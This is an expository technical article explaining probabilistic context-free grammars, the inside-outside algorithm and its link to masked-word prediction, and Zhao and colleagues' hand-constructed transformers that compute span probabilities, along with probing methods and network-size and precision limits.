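# Do transformers trained on probabilistic context-free grammars compute inside-outside span probabilities?

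## Probabilistic grammars, span probabilities and masked-word prediction

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rewriting rules, each with a probability, that generates sentences by expanding a start symbol into a tree whose leaves are words. Given the grammar and a sentence, the inside-outside algorithm, which James Baker introduced in 1979, computes the exact probability that each span of words forms a phrase in the sentence's tree. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, learns to predict missing words or the next word from a large number of sentences, without being given the grammar or the trees. Since 2023, several groups have trained transformers on sentences sampled from known PCFGs and searched the trained networks for the quantities that the inside-outside algorithm computes.

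When a PCFG generates the training text, its rules and the best possible predictions are both known, so researchers can measure how far a language model is from those predictions. They can't do this for English because nobody knows the true distribution of its words. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, point to a related problem for interpretability research. If a method finds no trace of a grammatical rule in a network, the network may lack the rule, the method may be bad, or the rule may never have mattered for prediction.

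### Rules and trees

Nowak and Cotterell (2023), in *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities*, define a PCFG by five components: a finite set of non-terminals (the hidden symbols), a finite set of terminals (the words), a start symbol S, a set of rewriting rules, and a probability for each rule. The probabilities of each non-terminal's rules sum to 1. Generation starts from S and replaces non-terminals at random according to these probabilities until only words remain. The replacements form a derivation tree, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its rules. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule depends only on the symbol being expanded and not on its neighbours, an independence that nearly every formula below relies on.

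The algorithms here assume Chomsky normal form, in which each rule turns a non-terminal into either two non-terminals (A→B C) or one word (A→w). Every PCFG has an equivalent in this form, so the assumption loses no generality. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that some non-terminals only split in two, while the others, called preterminals, only produce words.

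Even when the probabilities of each symbol's rules sum to 1, the probabilities of all finite sentences may sum to less than 1. For example, if S→S S has probability 0.6 and S→a has probability 0.4, the probability s that the expansion ever stops is the smaller root of s = 0.4 + 0.6s², which is 2/3. The remaining third of the probability goes to trees that grow forever. A grammar is "tight" if the probabilities of its finite sentences sum to 1, and the rest of this discussion assumes tightness.

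A small grammar will serve as the example throughout:

| Symbol | Rules and probabilities |
|---|---|
| S | S→A D 0.6; S→E B 0.4 |
| D | D→A B 0.5; D→B A 0.5 |
| E | E→A A 0.5; E→B A 0.5 |
| A (preterminal) | A→x 0.9; A→y 0.1 |
| B (preterminal) | B→x 0.2; B→y 0.8 |

Every sentence of this grammar has three words. The sentence "x x y" is ambiguous because S→A D groups it as x (x y) and S→E B groups it as (x x) y. Each grouping allows two labellings, so the sentence has four trees, with probabilities 0.1944, 0.0054, 0.1296 and 0.0288. The probability of the sentence is their sum, 0.3582.

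### Inside probabilities

Listing every tree is practical for a three-word sentence but not for much longer ones. A 25-word sentence has about 1.3 trillion binary bracketings, without counting labels. These bracketings share most of their parts, so dynamic programming can store the answer for each part once and reuse it.

The part in question is a span, a run of adjacent words from position i to position j. The inside probability α(A,i,j) is the probability that non-terminal A generates exactly the words of that span. For a single word it is just the rule probability, α(A,i,i) = Pr(A→wᵢ), or zero if no such rule exists. For a longer span, A must first split into some B and C, and the words must divide between them after some position k:

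$$\alpha(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}\Pr(A\to B\,C)\;\alpha(B,i,k)\;\alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

Every term on the right concerns a shorter span, so the computation runs from short spans to long ones. In "x x y", the last two words give

α(D,2,3) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37,

where the two terms are the rules D→A B and D→B A. The first two words give α(E,1,2) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.495. At the top,

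α(S,1,3) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 0.495 × 0.8 = 0.1998 + 0.1584 = 0.3582,

the same total as before. The two terms of this last sum belong to the two bracketings. Divided by the total, they are the posterior probabilities of x (x y) and (x x) y given the words: 0.558 and 0.442.

The running time is cubic in sentence length because the procedure visits every combination of start, end and split point. A sentence of n words has (n+1)n(n−1)/6 such combinations, which comes to 4 for three words, 2,600 for 25 words and 20,825 for 50 words, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight. At each combination the procedure tries every binary rule. A grammar with |N| non-terminals has |N|³ binary rules if all possible rules exist, and the plain algorithm then takes time proportional to n³|N|³. The older CKY parser fills the same table of spans, but it records which symbols are possible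 or which tree is best, while the inside pass adds up probabilities.

### Outside probabilities and span marginals

An inside probability doesn't take into account the rest of the sentence, so a nonterminal can have a positive inside probability for a span it never covers in a complete tree. In the example, D can produce "x x", with α(D,1,2) = 0.18, but no complete tree has D over the first two words because D appears only as the right-hand child of S. The outside probability β(A,i,j) covers the rest of the sentence. It is the probability of generating all the words outside the span, with A in place of the span.

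For the whole sentence there is nothing outside, so β(S,1,n) = 1, and β(A,1,n) = 0 for every other symbol. For a shorter span, A is either the right child of some parent B, with a sibling C on its left, or the left child, with the sibling on its right:

$$\beta(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}\Pr(B\to C\,A)\,\alpha(C,k,i-1)\,\beta(B,k,j)\;+\;\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=j+1}^{n}\Pr(B\to A\,C)\,\alpha(C,j+1,k)\,\beta(B,i,k)$$

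The split point in the second sum starts at j+1, as in Collins's *The Inside-Outside Algorithm*. (Zhao and colleagues misprint this lower limit as i+1 in their main text but give it correctly in their appendix.) Each term needs the outside probability of a longer span, so this pass runs from long spans to short ones, after the inside pass has finished. In the example, β(D,2,3) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is the probability of the rule S→A D times the probability that A produces the first word. Likewise, β(E,1,2) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

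The product μ(A,i,j) = α(A,i,j) × β(A,i,j) is the span marginal. Collins explains the product by splitting each tree with A over the span into an outside tree, with a gap labelled A, and an inside tree that fills the gap. Any outside tree fits with any inside tree because the grammar is context-free, so the sum over whole trees is a sum over all pairs, which factors into the sum over inside trees times the sum over outside trees. Dividing μ by the probability of the sentence gives the probability that A covers the span, given the words.

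| Symbol and span | Words | α | β | μ | μ / 0.3582 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, 1–3 | x x y | 0.3582 | 1 | 0.3582 | 1 |
| D, 2–3 | x y | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.1998 | 0.558 |
| E, 1–2 | x x | 0.495 | 0.32 | 0.1584 | 0.442 |
| D, 1–2 | x x | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, 2–3 | x y | 0.055 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, 2–2 | x | 0.9 | 0.392 | 0.3528 | 0.985 |
| B, 2–2 | x | 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.0054 | 0.015 |

Baker used these marginals to learn rule probabilities from unparsed text, by repeatedly computing each rule's expected count and adjusting the grammar to match. A parser can also use them to choose the tree whose spans have the highest total marginal probability, which here is x (x y).

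Eisner (2016), in *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop*, interprets the outside probability β as a derivative. The inside pass computes the probability of the sentence through additions and multiplications, and a span's β is the derivative of that probability with respect to the span's inside probability α. If α(D,2,3) rose by 0.01, the probability of "x x y" would rise by 0.0054, which is 0.01 times β(D,2,3). The outside pass is therefore backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a neural network, applied to the inside pass. It adds only a constant factor to the running time.

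(The letters are not standard. Collins and Zhao and colleagues write α for inside and β for outside. Eisner, Nowak and Cotterell, and Jumelet and Zuidema use β for inside, and where they need a letter for outside it is α.)

### Predicting a hidden word

None of this so far involves predicting words. The link is short, and Zhao and colleagues and Jumelet and Zuidema found it independently in 2023. Suppose one word of a sentence, at position i, is hidden, and the task is to give a probability to each candidate word w. Some preterminal A stands over the gap, so the answer is a sum over the possibilities for A:

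$$\Pr(w_i=w\mid \text{rest})=\sum_A \Pr(w_i=w\mid A\text{ over }i,\ \text{rest})\;\Pr(A\text{ over }i\mid\text{rest})$$

The first factor simplifies at once. Given that A stands over position i, the neighbouring words carry no further information about the word there, so the factor equals Pr(A→w). For the second factor, β(A,i,i) is by definition the joint probability of all the other words and of A in the gap. Summing it over all preterminals gives the probability of the other words alone, and dividing by that sum turns the joint probability into a conditional one:

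$$\Pr(w_i=w\mid\text{rest})=\sum_A \Pr(A\to w)\,\frac{\beta(A,i,i)}{\sum_B\beta(B,i,i)}$$

Both sums run over preterminals only, since no other symbol can cover a single word. The calculation doesn't use the hidden word, because β(A,i,i) depends only on the words outside position i.

In "x ? y", the middle word is hidden. The table above gives the outside probabilities at that position, 0.392 for A and 0.027 for B. They sum to 0.419, so A stands over the gap with probability 0.936, and the hidden word is x with probability (0.9 × 0.392 + 0.2 × 0.027) / 0.419 = 0.855. If the input is "x ? x" instead, the outside probabilities become 0.098 for A and 0.243 for B. B is now more likely than A, and the probability of x falls to 0.401. The third word affects the prediction for the second only through the trees, because the grammar has no rule that links one word directly to another.

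Correct predictions also require summing over trees. Suppose a parser predicted the masked word using only the preterminal in the single most probable tree. For "x ? y", that tree has A in the middle, so x would get a probability of 0.9, close to the correct 0.855. For "x ? x", the most probable tree has B in the middle, so x would get 0.2 instead of the correct 0.401. This is why Zhao and colleagues single out inside-outside among parsing algorithms. CKY also finds trees, but it has no such explicit connection to the masked-word task.

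### Many masks, and the lowest possible loss

Models such as BERT and RoBERTa train with several words hidden at once, often about 15% of them, but the formula above assumes that all the other words are visible. Zhao and colleagues handle this by changing the grammar: they add the mask to the vocabulary, give every preterminal A the rule A→? with probability m (the masking rate), and multiply every other word probability by 1−m. Sentences from the new grammar have exactly the same distribution as randomly masked sentences from the old one. Inside-outside then runs unchanged on the new grammar, and the outside probabilities at any masked position give the right distribution over preterminals there. Combining this with the original word probabilities Pr(A→w) gives a distribution over words.

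The other masks don't distort the prediction because each contributes the same factor m whichever preterminal produced it, and this factor cancels in the division. This is equivalent to setting α(A,j,j) to 1 for every preterminal A at a masked position j, which allows any word there. For "x ? ?", the outside probabilities at the middle position are 0.49 for A and 0.27 for B, so x has probability 0.495 / 0.76 = 0.651. As expected, this lies between the two answers for a visible third word.

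A masked model's training loss is the average negative log probability it gives to the hidden word. For any fixed context, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities. Inside-outside computes those probabilities, so no predictor can have a lower expected loss on data from the grammar. Using natural logarithms, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.414 for "x ? y" and 0.673 for "x ? x". Predicting from the single best tree would give expected losses of 0.424 and 0.779.

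Zhao and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to expect that masked training pushes a network towards inside-outside, or towards the quantities it computes. This conjecture is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because the theorem concerns only outputs, and any other procedure with the same outputs would reach the same loss.

### Why next-word prediction is different

An autoregressive model, such as those of the GPT family, reads from the left and predicts the next word. The outside probability of a position includes the words to its right, which this model has not seen. It does not know how many of them there will be, either. What it needs is the prefix probability: the total probability of all sentences that begin with the words so far. Stolcke (1993), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, a report whose journal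 version appeared in 1995, gives the next-word distribution as a ratio of two of these:

$$\Pr(w_{i+1}\mid w_1\cdots w_i)=\frac{\Pr(\text{sentence begins } w_1\cdots w_{i+1})}{\Pr(\text{sentence begins } w_1\cdots w_i)}$$

In the example only "x x y" and "x x x" begin with "x x". Their probabilities are 0.3582 and 0.1368, so the prefix has probability 0.495 and Pr(y | x x) = 0.3582 / 0.495 = 0.724. (The match with α(E,1,2) is an accident of this grammar.)

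The toy grammar is an easy case because all its sentences have the same length. In general, a prefix can have infinitely many continuations, and a symbol can reach its first word through infinitely many chains of expansions. Stolcke illustrates such chains with the grammar S→a (probability p) and S→S b (probability q = 1−p). S may expand into S b any number of times before the first word appears, so a correct calculation has to add up p + qp + q²p + … = 1. All such chains can be summed in advance. Let P be the matrix whose (X, Y) entry is the probability that symbol X expands into a pair beginning with Y. Then I + P + P² + … = (I − P)⁻¹ covers chains of every length, and requires only one matrix inversion per grammar.

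With that matrix in hand, an older algorithm by Jelinek and Lafferty (1991), which Nowak and Cotterell restate and speed up, computes prefix probabilities by a recursion much like the inside one. Write π(X,i,k) for the probability that X generates a string beginning with words i to k, and ξ(Y Z|X) for the total weight of all leftmost chains from X down to a pair Y Z. Then

$$\pi(X,i,k)=\sum_{Y,Z}\xi(Y\,Z\mid X)\sum_{j=i}^{k-1}\alpha(Y,i,j)\;\pi(Z,j+1,k)$$

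The formula uses the inside probability of Y because Y is a finished phrase, and the prefix probability of Z because Z is still open. For "x x", the contributing pairs are A D (weight 0.6), A A (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) and B A (also 0.2). D begins with x with probability 0.55, so the sum is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.495, as before.

Stolcke's algorithm computes the same numbers in one left-to-right pass, updating the prefix probability as each word arrives. In the worst case it takes cubic time and quadratic memory, as inside-outside does. Nowak and Cotterell speed up the Jelinek–Lafferty method for large grammars by storing intermediate sums that the original recomputes. The original takes time proportional to n³|N|³ + |N|⁴, and their version takes time proportional to n²|N|³ + n³|N|².

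Span probabilities are therefore useful to the two kinds of model in different ways. A masked model can use outside probabilities from both directions. An autoregressive model can use the inside probabilities of phrases that have already ended, but a full marginal μ also depends on later words. After "x x", the grouping x (x …) has probability 0.6, which changes to 0.558 if the next word is y and 0.711 if it is x. At the second word, a left-to-right model could at best hold the 0.6. Zhao and colleagues proved their optimality theorem only for masked models and named the autoregressive case as an open question.

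### Transformers and probes

A transformer represents each position in the input by a vector, a list of numbers called its hidden state. At the start (layer 0), this vector encodes only the word and its position. Each layer in turn updates all the vectors, and the network computes its word predictions from the final ones. Zhao and colleagues' baseline model, RoBERTa-base, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

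Information moves between positions only through attention heads, and RoBERTa-base has 12 of these in each layer. For position i, a head compares a "query" vector computed from the hidden state at i with a "key" vector computed from the hidden state at each position j. It converts the resulting scores into attention weights, which are normally positive and sum to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of transformed hidden states from all positions j. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Heads can attend in both directions in a masked model, but only to the current and earlier positions in an autoregressive one. The architecture has no built-in representation of spans or grammar symbols, but Zhao and colleagues proved that a transformer with suitable hand-chosen weights can run both the inside and outside recursions.

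Researchers use probes to find out what information a trained network's hidden states contain. A probe is a small supervised model that learns to predict a chosen quantity from those states. To look for span marginals, for instance, Zhao and colleagues give the probe the hidden states of a span's first and last words and train it to output a rescaled version of the marginal that inside-outside assigns to the span. Their probes are either linear or have one hidden layer of 16 units.

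A probe can succeed by computing the answer from the identity of the words, rather than by finding it already encoded in the model's vectors. Two measures help check for this. Sensitivity is the probe's gain over the same probe on layer 0, where the vectors carry no context. Selectivity is its gain over the same probe trained on random labels, where each word (or pair of words, for spans) gets an arbitrary fixed label. A probe that also does well on random labels has enough capacity to memorise, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence that the vectors encode the answer.

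A high score that survives both checks still only shows that the information is present and readable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their network may run inside-outside, approximate it, or do something quite different whose by-products happen to correlate with the marginals. For the toy grammar, a lookup table with twelve entries, one for each position and pair of visible words, would make every single-mask prediction perfectly without representing any spans. Such a table isn't feasible for realistic grammars, but less demanding statistical shortcuts may be. The experiments therefore need to test whether a trained network computes α, β and μ on the way to its predictions or only predicts as if it did.

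## A transformer built to run the inside-outside algorithm

Zhao and colleagues proved that a transformer can run the inside-outside algorithm by giving two constructions with hand-chosen weights. Both work for any PCFG and compute every inside and outside probability of any sentence up to a maximum length chosen in advance. The researchers then worked out how small such a network could be for an English grammar if it only had to be approximately right.

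| | First construction | Second construction |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2L−1 | 2L−1 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4\|N\| | \|N\| |
| Numbers in each hidden state | (4\|N\|+1)L | 2\|N\|L+1 |

Here |N| is the number of non-terminals, including preterminals. The second construction saves heads and width by representing positions differently.

### Dividing the table of spans among the words

The inside-outside algorithm fills a table with one cell per span, whereas a transformer has one hidden state per word. The first construction therefore keeps each span's probabilities in two places, at the span's first word and at its last. The hidden state at position i has four blocks of |N|L numbers:

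- inside probabilities of spans that start at i
- inside probabilities of spans that end at i
- outside probabilities of spans that start at i
- outside probabilities of spans that end at i

Within a block, the first |N| numbers belong to one-word spans, the next |N| to two-word spans, and so on. Another L coordinates encode the position i, with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The total width is (4|N|+1)L.

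At the input, nearly all of these coordinates are zero. The vector for a word w contains only its position and the rule probabilities Pr(A→w), which are the inside probabilities of a one-word span. The layers fill in the rest, and residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, carry the earlier results forward.

### An attention score that equals an inside probability

In an ordinary attention head, the scores determine which positions the head reads from, and the value vectors supply the content. In this construction, the score itself is the result of the calculation.

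Layer ℓ computes the inside probabilities of all spans of ℓ+1 words, with separate heads for each symbol A. In a span from i to j, the left child starts at i, so its inside probability is in the hidden state eᵢ, and the right child ends at j, so its inside probability is in eⱼ. The attention score is eⱼᵀQeᵢ, where Q is the query matrix and the key matrix is the identity. It multiplies each entry of eⱼ by each entry of eᵢ, weights each product by the matching entry of Q, and adds the results.

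Zhao and colleagues put A's rule probabilities Pr(A→B C) into the blocks of Q that combine a left child of a words with a right child of b words, for every a and b that add up to ℓ+1. The score is then

$$\sum_{a+b=\ell+1}\;\sum_{B,C}\Pr(A\to B\,C)\;\alpha(B,i,i+a-1)\;\alpha(C,j-b+1,j)\;-\;\zeta\,[\,j-i\neq\ell\,]$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and ζ is a large constant. If j = i+ℓ, the right child starts directly after the left child ends. The sum over lengths then runs over the possible split points, and the score equals α(A,i,j).

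The last term lowers the scores of all other pairs of positions. In "x x y", for example, layer 1 computes two-word spans, but without this term its head for D would give positions 1 and 3 a score of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37, as if the first and third words were neighbours. An extra block of Q, which acts only on the position coordinates, subtracts ζ from the score of every pair at the wrong distance. In the inside pass, ζ = L is large enough to make these scores negative, because each of the at most L−1 split points contributes at most 1. ReLU, which replaces the usual softmax, then sets the negative scores to zero.

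The only positive score left at position i is α(A,i,i+ℓ). Zhao and colleagues leave the value matrix implicit, but it only has to supply a 1 in the coordinate reserved for this number. A second head for each symbol computes the copy stored at the span's last word. Each span length from 2 to L takes one layer, so the inside pass uses the first L−1 layers.

### The outside pass

Layer L prepares the second half by setting the outside probability of the start symbol over the whole sentence to 1 and using two of its heads to move the inside probabilities by one position. The move is necessary because a span's sibling lies just beyond its edge. For a span that starts at i, a left sibling ends at i−1, so the sibling's inside probability has to move to position i before a head there can use it.

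The remaining L−1 layers process spans from long to short. Layer L+1 computes outside probabilities for spans of L−1 words, and layer 2L−1 computes them for single words. The query matrices again contain rule probabilities, but now for the rules in which A is a child. These are Pr(B→C A) when the sibling is on the left and Pr(B→A C) when it is on the right. The two cases need separate heads, and each result has to go to both ends of the span, so every symbol needs four heads, for a total of 4|N|. The inside layers use only half of these heads.

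For the example grammar, L is 3 and |N| is 5, so the first construction has five layers, 20 heads per layer and 63 numbers in each hidden state. For "x x y" it computes the following values:

| Layer | Quantity | Non-zero values |
|---|---|---|
| Input | α, one word | A: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1; B: 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 |
| 1 | α, two words | D: 0.18 (1–2), 0.37 (2–3); E: 0.495 (1–2), 0.055 (2–3) |
| 2 | α, three words | S: 0.3582 |
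| 3 | Start of the outside pass | β(S,1,3) = 1; inside values move by one position |
| 4 | β, two words | E: 0.32 (1–2); D: 0.54 (2–3) |
| 5 | β, one word | A: 0.366, 0.392, 0.054; B: 0.144, 0.027, 0.441 |

At each of the three positions, α × β summed over A and B gives 0.3582, the probability of the sentence, as it should.

In layer 5, for example, one head adds the cases in which A is a right child under E and the first word is its sibling, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.176. Another head computes the case in which A is a left child under D and the third word is its sibling, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.216. The two results add up to β(A,2,2) = 0.392.

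If the second word is hidden, the final hidden state at position 2 still contains 0.392 and 0.027. The two theorems don't include the last step, which turns these numbers into a prediction. No coordinate contains a span marginal, because the network keeps α and β separate and μ is their product. A linear probe can't multiply two coordinates, so a probe for μ would need some nonlinearity even if the network ran the algorithm exactly.

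### How relative positions save heads

The first construction adds up all the split points within a single score, so it needs information from both ends of the span. In the second construction, the head attends to a different position for each split point. To compute α(A,i,j), the head for A at the last word j attends to every position k from i to j−1. The left child ends at k and the right child ends at j, so their inside probabilities are in the hidden states at k and j respectively. The score for k is one term of the recursion, and attention sums over positions, so the head's output is the complete inside probability.

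Inside probabilities therefore only have to be stored at the last word of each span, and outside probabilities at the first. A single head can compute both parts of an outside probability, because the terms with a left sibling come from positions to the left of the span and the terms with a right sibling come from positions to its right. Each symbol then needs one head instead of four, and each hidden state needs two blocks of |N|L numbers instead of four. The example grammar needs 5 heads per layer and 31 numbers per hidden state.

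The harder part is to stop the head from combining spans that aren't adjacent. In layer 2, the head for S at position 3 computes α(S,1,3). The key matrix reorders the inside probabilities at each attended position so that each span is paired with a span at position 3 and their lengths add up to three words. But spans whose lengths add up to three aren't always adjacent. At position 2, the head should combine "x x" (words 1–2) with "y" (word 3), but "x" (word 2) is also paired with "x y" (words 2–3). This second pair counts word 2 twice and would wrongly add 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.1998 to α(S,1,3).

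To prevent this, the construction adds 1 to the entries of the key vector that fit the distance between the two positions, subtracts 1 from all entries, and applies ReLU to each. The correct entries keep their values, while the wrong 0.9 becomes −0.1 and then 0. Inside and outside probabilities are never greater than 1, so every wrong entry becomes 0. For positions that can't be split points, the construction subtracts a large ζ instead, so ReLU sets every entry to 0.

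The two remaining scores, 0.1998 and 0.1584, belong to the two bracketings of the sentence and add up to 0.3582. If a trained network worked this way, its attention weights would directly show how likely each split is.

### From five symbols to an English grammar

A realistic grammar has far more than five symbols. The PCFG that Zhao and colleagues learned from the Penn Treebank (PTB), a corpus of English sentences with hand-annotated parse trees, has about 1,600 non-terminals, 720 of them preterminals. For an average PTB sentence of about 25 words, the second construction needs 49 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and hidden states of about 80,000 numbers. The first would need 6,400 heads per layer and hidden states of about 160,000 numbers. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and hidden states of 768 numbers.

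The first way to shrink the network is to ignore rare symbols. A very small share of the non-terminals accounts for most of the spans in the treebank, so Zhao and colleagues computed probabilities only for the most frequent in-terminals (their name for the non-terminals that split in two) and the 45 most frequent preterminals.

The head count then depends mainly on the in-terminals. The inside probabilities of preterminals are part of the input and need no heads. The network computes their outside probabilities only in the last layer, and it can split that computation across several layers. With 20 in-terminals and 45 preterminals, three layers of 20 heads can replace one layer of 45, so the network has 2L+1 layers.

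The width also falls, to at most 275+40L. The 20 in-terminals can produce only 268 of the 720 preterminals directly, so each hidden state needs at most 270 numbers for the inside probabilities of single words, 20(L−1) for the inside probabilities of longer spans, 20(L−1) for the outside probabilities of in-terminals, and 45 for the outside probabilities of preterminals.

The second reduction relies on probabilities for different symbols tending to rise and fall together. In a given layer of the second construction, all symbols share the same key matrix and differ only in their query matrices. A single head that uses a weighted sum of these query matrices therefore computes the same weighted sum of the symbols' inside probabilities. Fifteen heads can compute 15 such sums, from which a linear layer approximately recovers the 20 original probabilities.

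Zhao and colleagues chose the weights for each span length by collecting the marginals of the 20 symbols over all spans of that length in the corpus, building a correlation matrix from them, and keeping its leading eigenvectors. Results were worse when they used the same weights for every length or learned separate weights for the inside and outside passes. They suspect that this heuristic isn't the best way to choose the weights.

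They measured how both reductions affected parsing and masked-word prediction. For each sentence in a held-out part of the PTB, they built the tree whose spans have the highest total marginal probability and compared it with the annotated tree using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the spans, ignoring labels. Sentence F1 averages the scores of individual sentences, while corpus F1 pools the spans from all sentences before computing one score. For prediction, they hid one word at a time in 200 sentences sampled from the grammar and computed the perplexity, the exponential of the masked-word loss. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely words.

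| Symbols computed | Heads per layer | Corpus F1 | Sentence F1 | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (exact algorithm) | about 1,600 | 75.90 | 78.77 | 50.80 | |
| 40 in-terminals, 45 preterminals | 40 | 72.45 | 75.43 | 54.09 | 6.5% |
| 20 in-terminals, 45 preterminals | 20 | 68.41 | 71.91 | 55.16 | 8.6% |
| 10 in-terminals, 45 preterminals | 10 | 57.14 | 60.32 | 59.57 | 17.3% |
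| 20 and 45, combined into 15 heads | 15 | 68.20 | 71.33 | 55.52 | 9.3% |
| 20 and 45, combined into 10 heads | 10 | 61.72 | 65.31 | 57.05 | 12.3% |

The exact algorithm scores only 78.77, because a PCFG is an imperfect model of English. The 15-head version scores about nine-tenths of that. A baseline that always branches to the right, ignoring the words, scores less than 40. With 10 heads, combining 20 symbols works better than dropping half of them (65.31 against 60.32).

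For sentences of 25 words, the final theorem gives a network of 51 layers, 15 heads per layer and hidden states of 1,275 numbers. (The theorem puts the rise in perplexity for this network at 8.6%, but the measured perplexities give 9.3%. The 8.6% belongs to the 20-head version, and the appendix attaches 9.29% to that version, so the two figures appear to have been swapped.)

With only 10 in-terminals, sentence F1 falls by 18 points, nearly a quarter of its value, while the masked-word loss rises only from 3.93 to 4.09, or about 4%. A masked model could therefore lose much of the tree structure with only a small increase in training loss. Even if training does push networks towards inside-outside, it may push only weakly towards the last few points of parsing accuracy.

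### What the sizes do and don't establish

Nobody ran a transformer with the 15-head network's weights. The scores in the table come from parsing software that Zhao and colleagues modified to make the same approximations as the network, so they measure the approximate algorithm.

The figures of 51 layers and 1,275 numbers are also based on the average sentence length, but L in the theorem is the maximum length. A network for sentences of up to 50 words would need 101 layers and 2,275 numbers per hidden state.

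All of these sizes are sufficient, but the theorems don't show that any of them is necessary. For instance, the network could use fewer layers. In the example, β(D,2,3) = 0.6 × 0.9 depends only on a rule and on the first word, so the network could compute it in layer 1 instead of layer 4. More generally, the outside probability of a long span requires only the inside probabilities of short siblings. The two passes could therefore run in parallel in roughly L layers, but the network would need more heads and a wider hidden state.

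The inside-then-outside order is a convenient choice, and a trained network could compute the same quantities in a different order. There is some evidence of a similar order in trained networks, though. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) found that the middle layers held the most abstract information about the tree and the later half refined the prediction.

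The number of heads isn't a firm requirement either. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues, 2024) studies weighted tree automata, which compute a vector for each node of a tree from the vectors of its two children. On a single tree, the inside recursion has this form. The paper's transformer needs a constant number of heads, however many states the automaton has, because attention only brings the children's vectors together and the feed-forward network multiplies them.

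The construction has two limitations. The input must already include the tree as brackets, so the network never has to sum over split points. The width of the feed-forward network also grows with the cube of the number of states, reaching about 4 billion for 1,600 symbols. The construction therefore moves most of the size from attention to the feed-forward network.

### Differences from a real transformer

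The constructions differ most from BERT in their attention function. Softmax makes the weights at each position sum to 1, but both constructions need the sum to carry information. In the first, each head has at most one positive score. Normalising over that one position would give a weight of 1 whatever the inside probability was, so the probability would be lost. In the second, softmax over the scores 0.1998 and 0.1584 would give weights of about 0.51 and 0.49, and the sum of the scores, 0.3582, would be lost.

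*Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that ReLU attention is a promising alternative to softmax in image models if the scores are divided by the sequence length. Dividing by a fixed number wouldn't break the construction, because the value matrix could multiply by the same number. But BERT and RoBERTa use softmax, so they can't run either construction unchanged. They would have to do the multiplications elsewhere, for example in the feed-forward networks, as Rizvi and colleagues do. The constructed networks also lack layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden states in real models and would change the stored probabilities.

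A head in the theorem is also bigger than a head in BERT. BERT divides its 768 numbers among 12 heads, so each head compares queries and keys of only 64 numbers. In the 15-head network, the query matrix is as wide as the whole hidden state, and for long spans it contains up to 24 blocks of rule probabilities, one for each possible pair of child lengths. With only 64 numbers, a head could represent fewer than three independent combinations of symbols per block. So 15 constructed heads could correspond to many more ordinary ones, and the similarity between 15 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks.

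Numerical precision is another problem, because inside probabilities of long spans are extremely small. The exact algorithm's perplexity of 50.8 gives a rough estimate of how small. It was measured with all the other words visible, and words are on average at least as hard to predict from the left context alone, so a typical 25-word sentence has a probability of at most about 50.8⁻²⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁴³. Ordinary 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and become zero below about 10⁻⁴⁵. By this estimate, the whole-sentence probability would keep only about two significant digits, and the probability of a sentence a few words longer would round to zero. In the common 16-bit format, whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, even the probability of a five-word span would round to zero.

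The network can fix this problem by multiplying every word probability at the input by 50. The inside probability of an n-word span then grows by a factor of 50ⁿ, and the recursion still holds. The outside probabilities at a masked position all grow by the same factor, which cancels when the network makes its prediction. The second construction would also need a constant larger than 1 in its ReLU step, because the rescaled values can exceed 1. So the algorithm can run at the precision real hardware offers, although the theorems as stated assume more.

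### Depth

The number of layers still depends on sentence length, and no such simple change removes that dependence. The approximations cut the number of heads by a factor of about 100 but add two layers. With 2L+1 layers for L words, RoBERTa-base's 12 layers would be enough for sentences of at most five words, and GPT-3's 96 layers for at most 47. Zhao and colleagues write that they don't know how to bring the number of layers close to BERT's, although the models they trained have at most 12.

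Later constructions avoid linear growth in special cases. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) builds an autoregressive transformer for grammars without recursion, in which no symbol can occur inside a phrase of its own type. All trees generated by a given grammar have the same depth d, and the network has d transformer blocks followed by 5d+7 feed-forward layers. Sentence length can grow exponentially with d, so this can be far fewer layers than linear growth would require.

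In exchange, the network must be wide, because each block needs one head for every possible tree shape. That number rises quickly. Parley's grammar has only three levels and allows two or three children per node, yet it has 1,872 possible shapes. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their result gives no tight bound for a corpus like the PTB. Their guarantee is also weaker than the one for inside-outside. It ensures that the network gives almost no probability to words that can't come next, but not that the possible words get the right probabilities.

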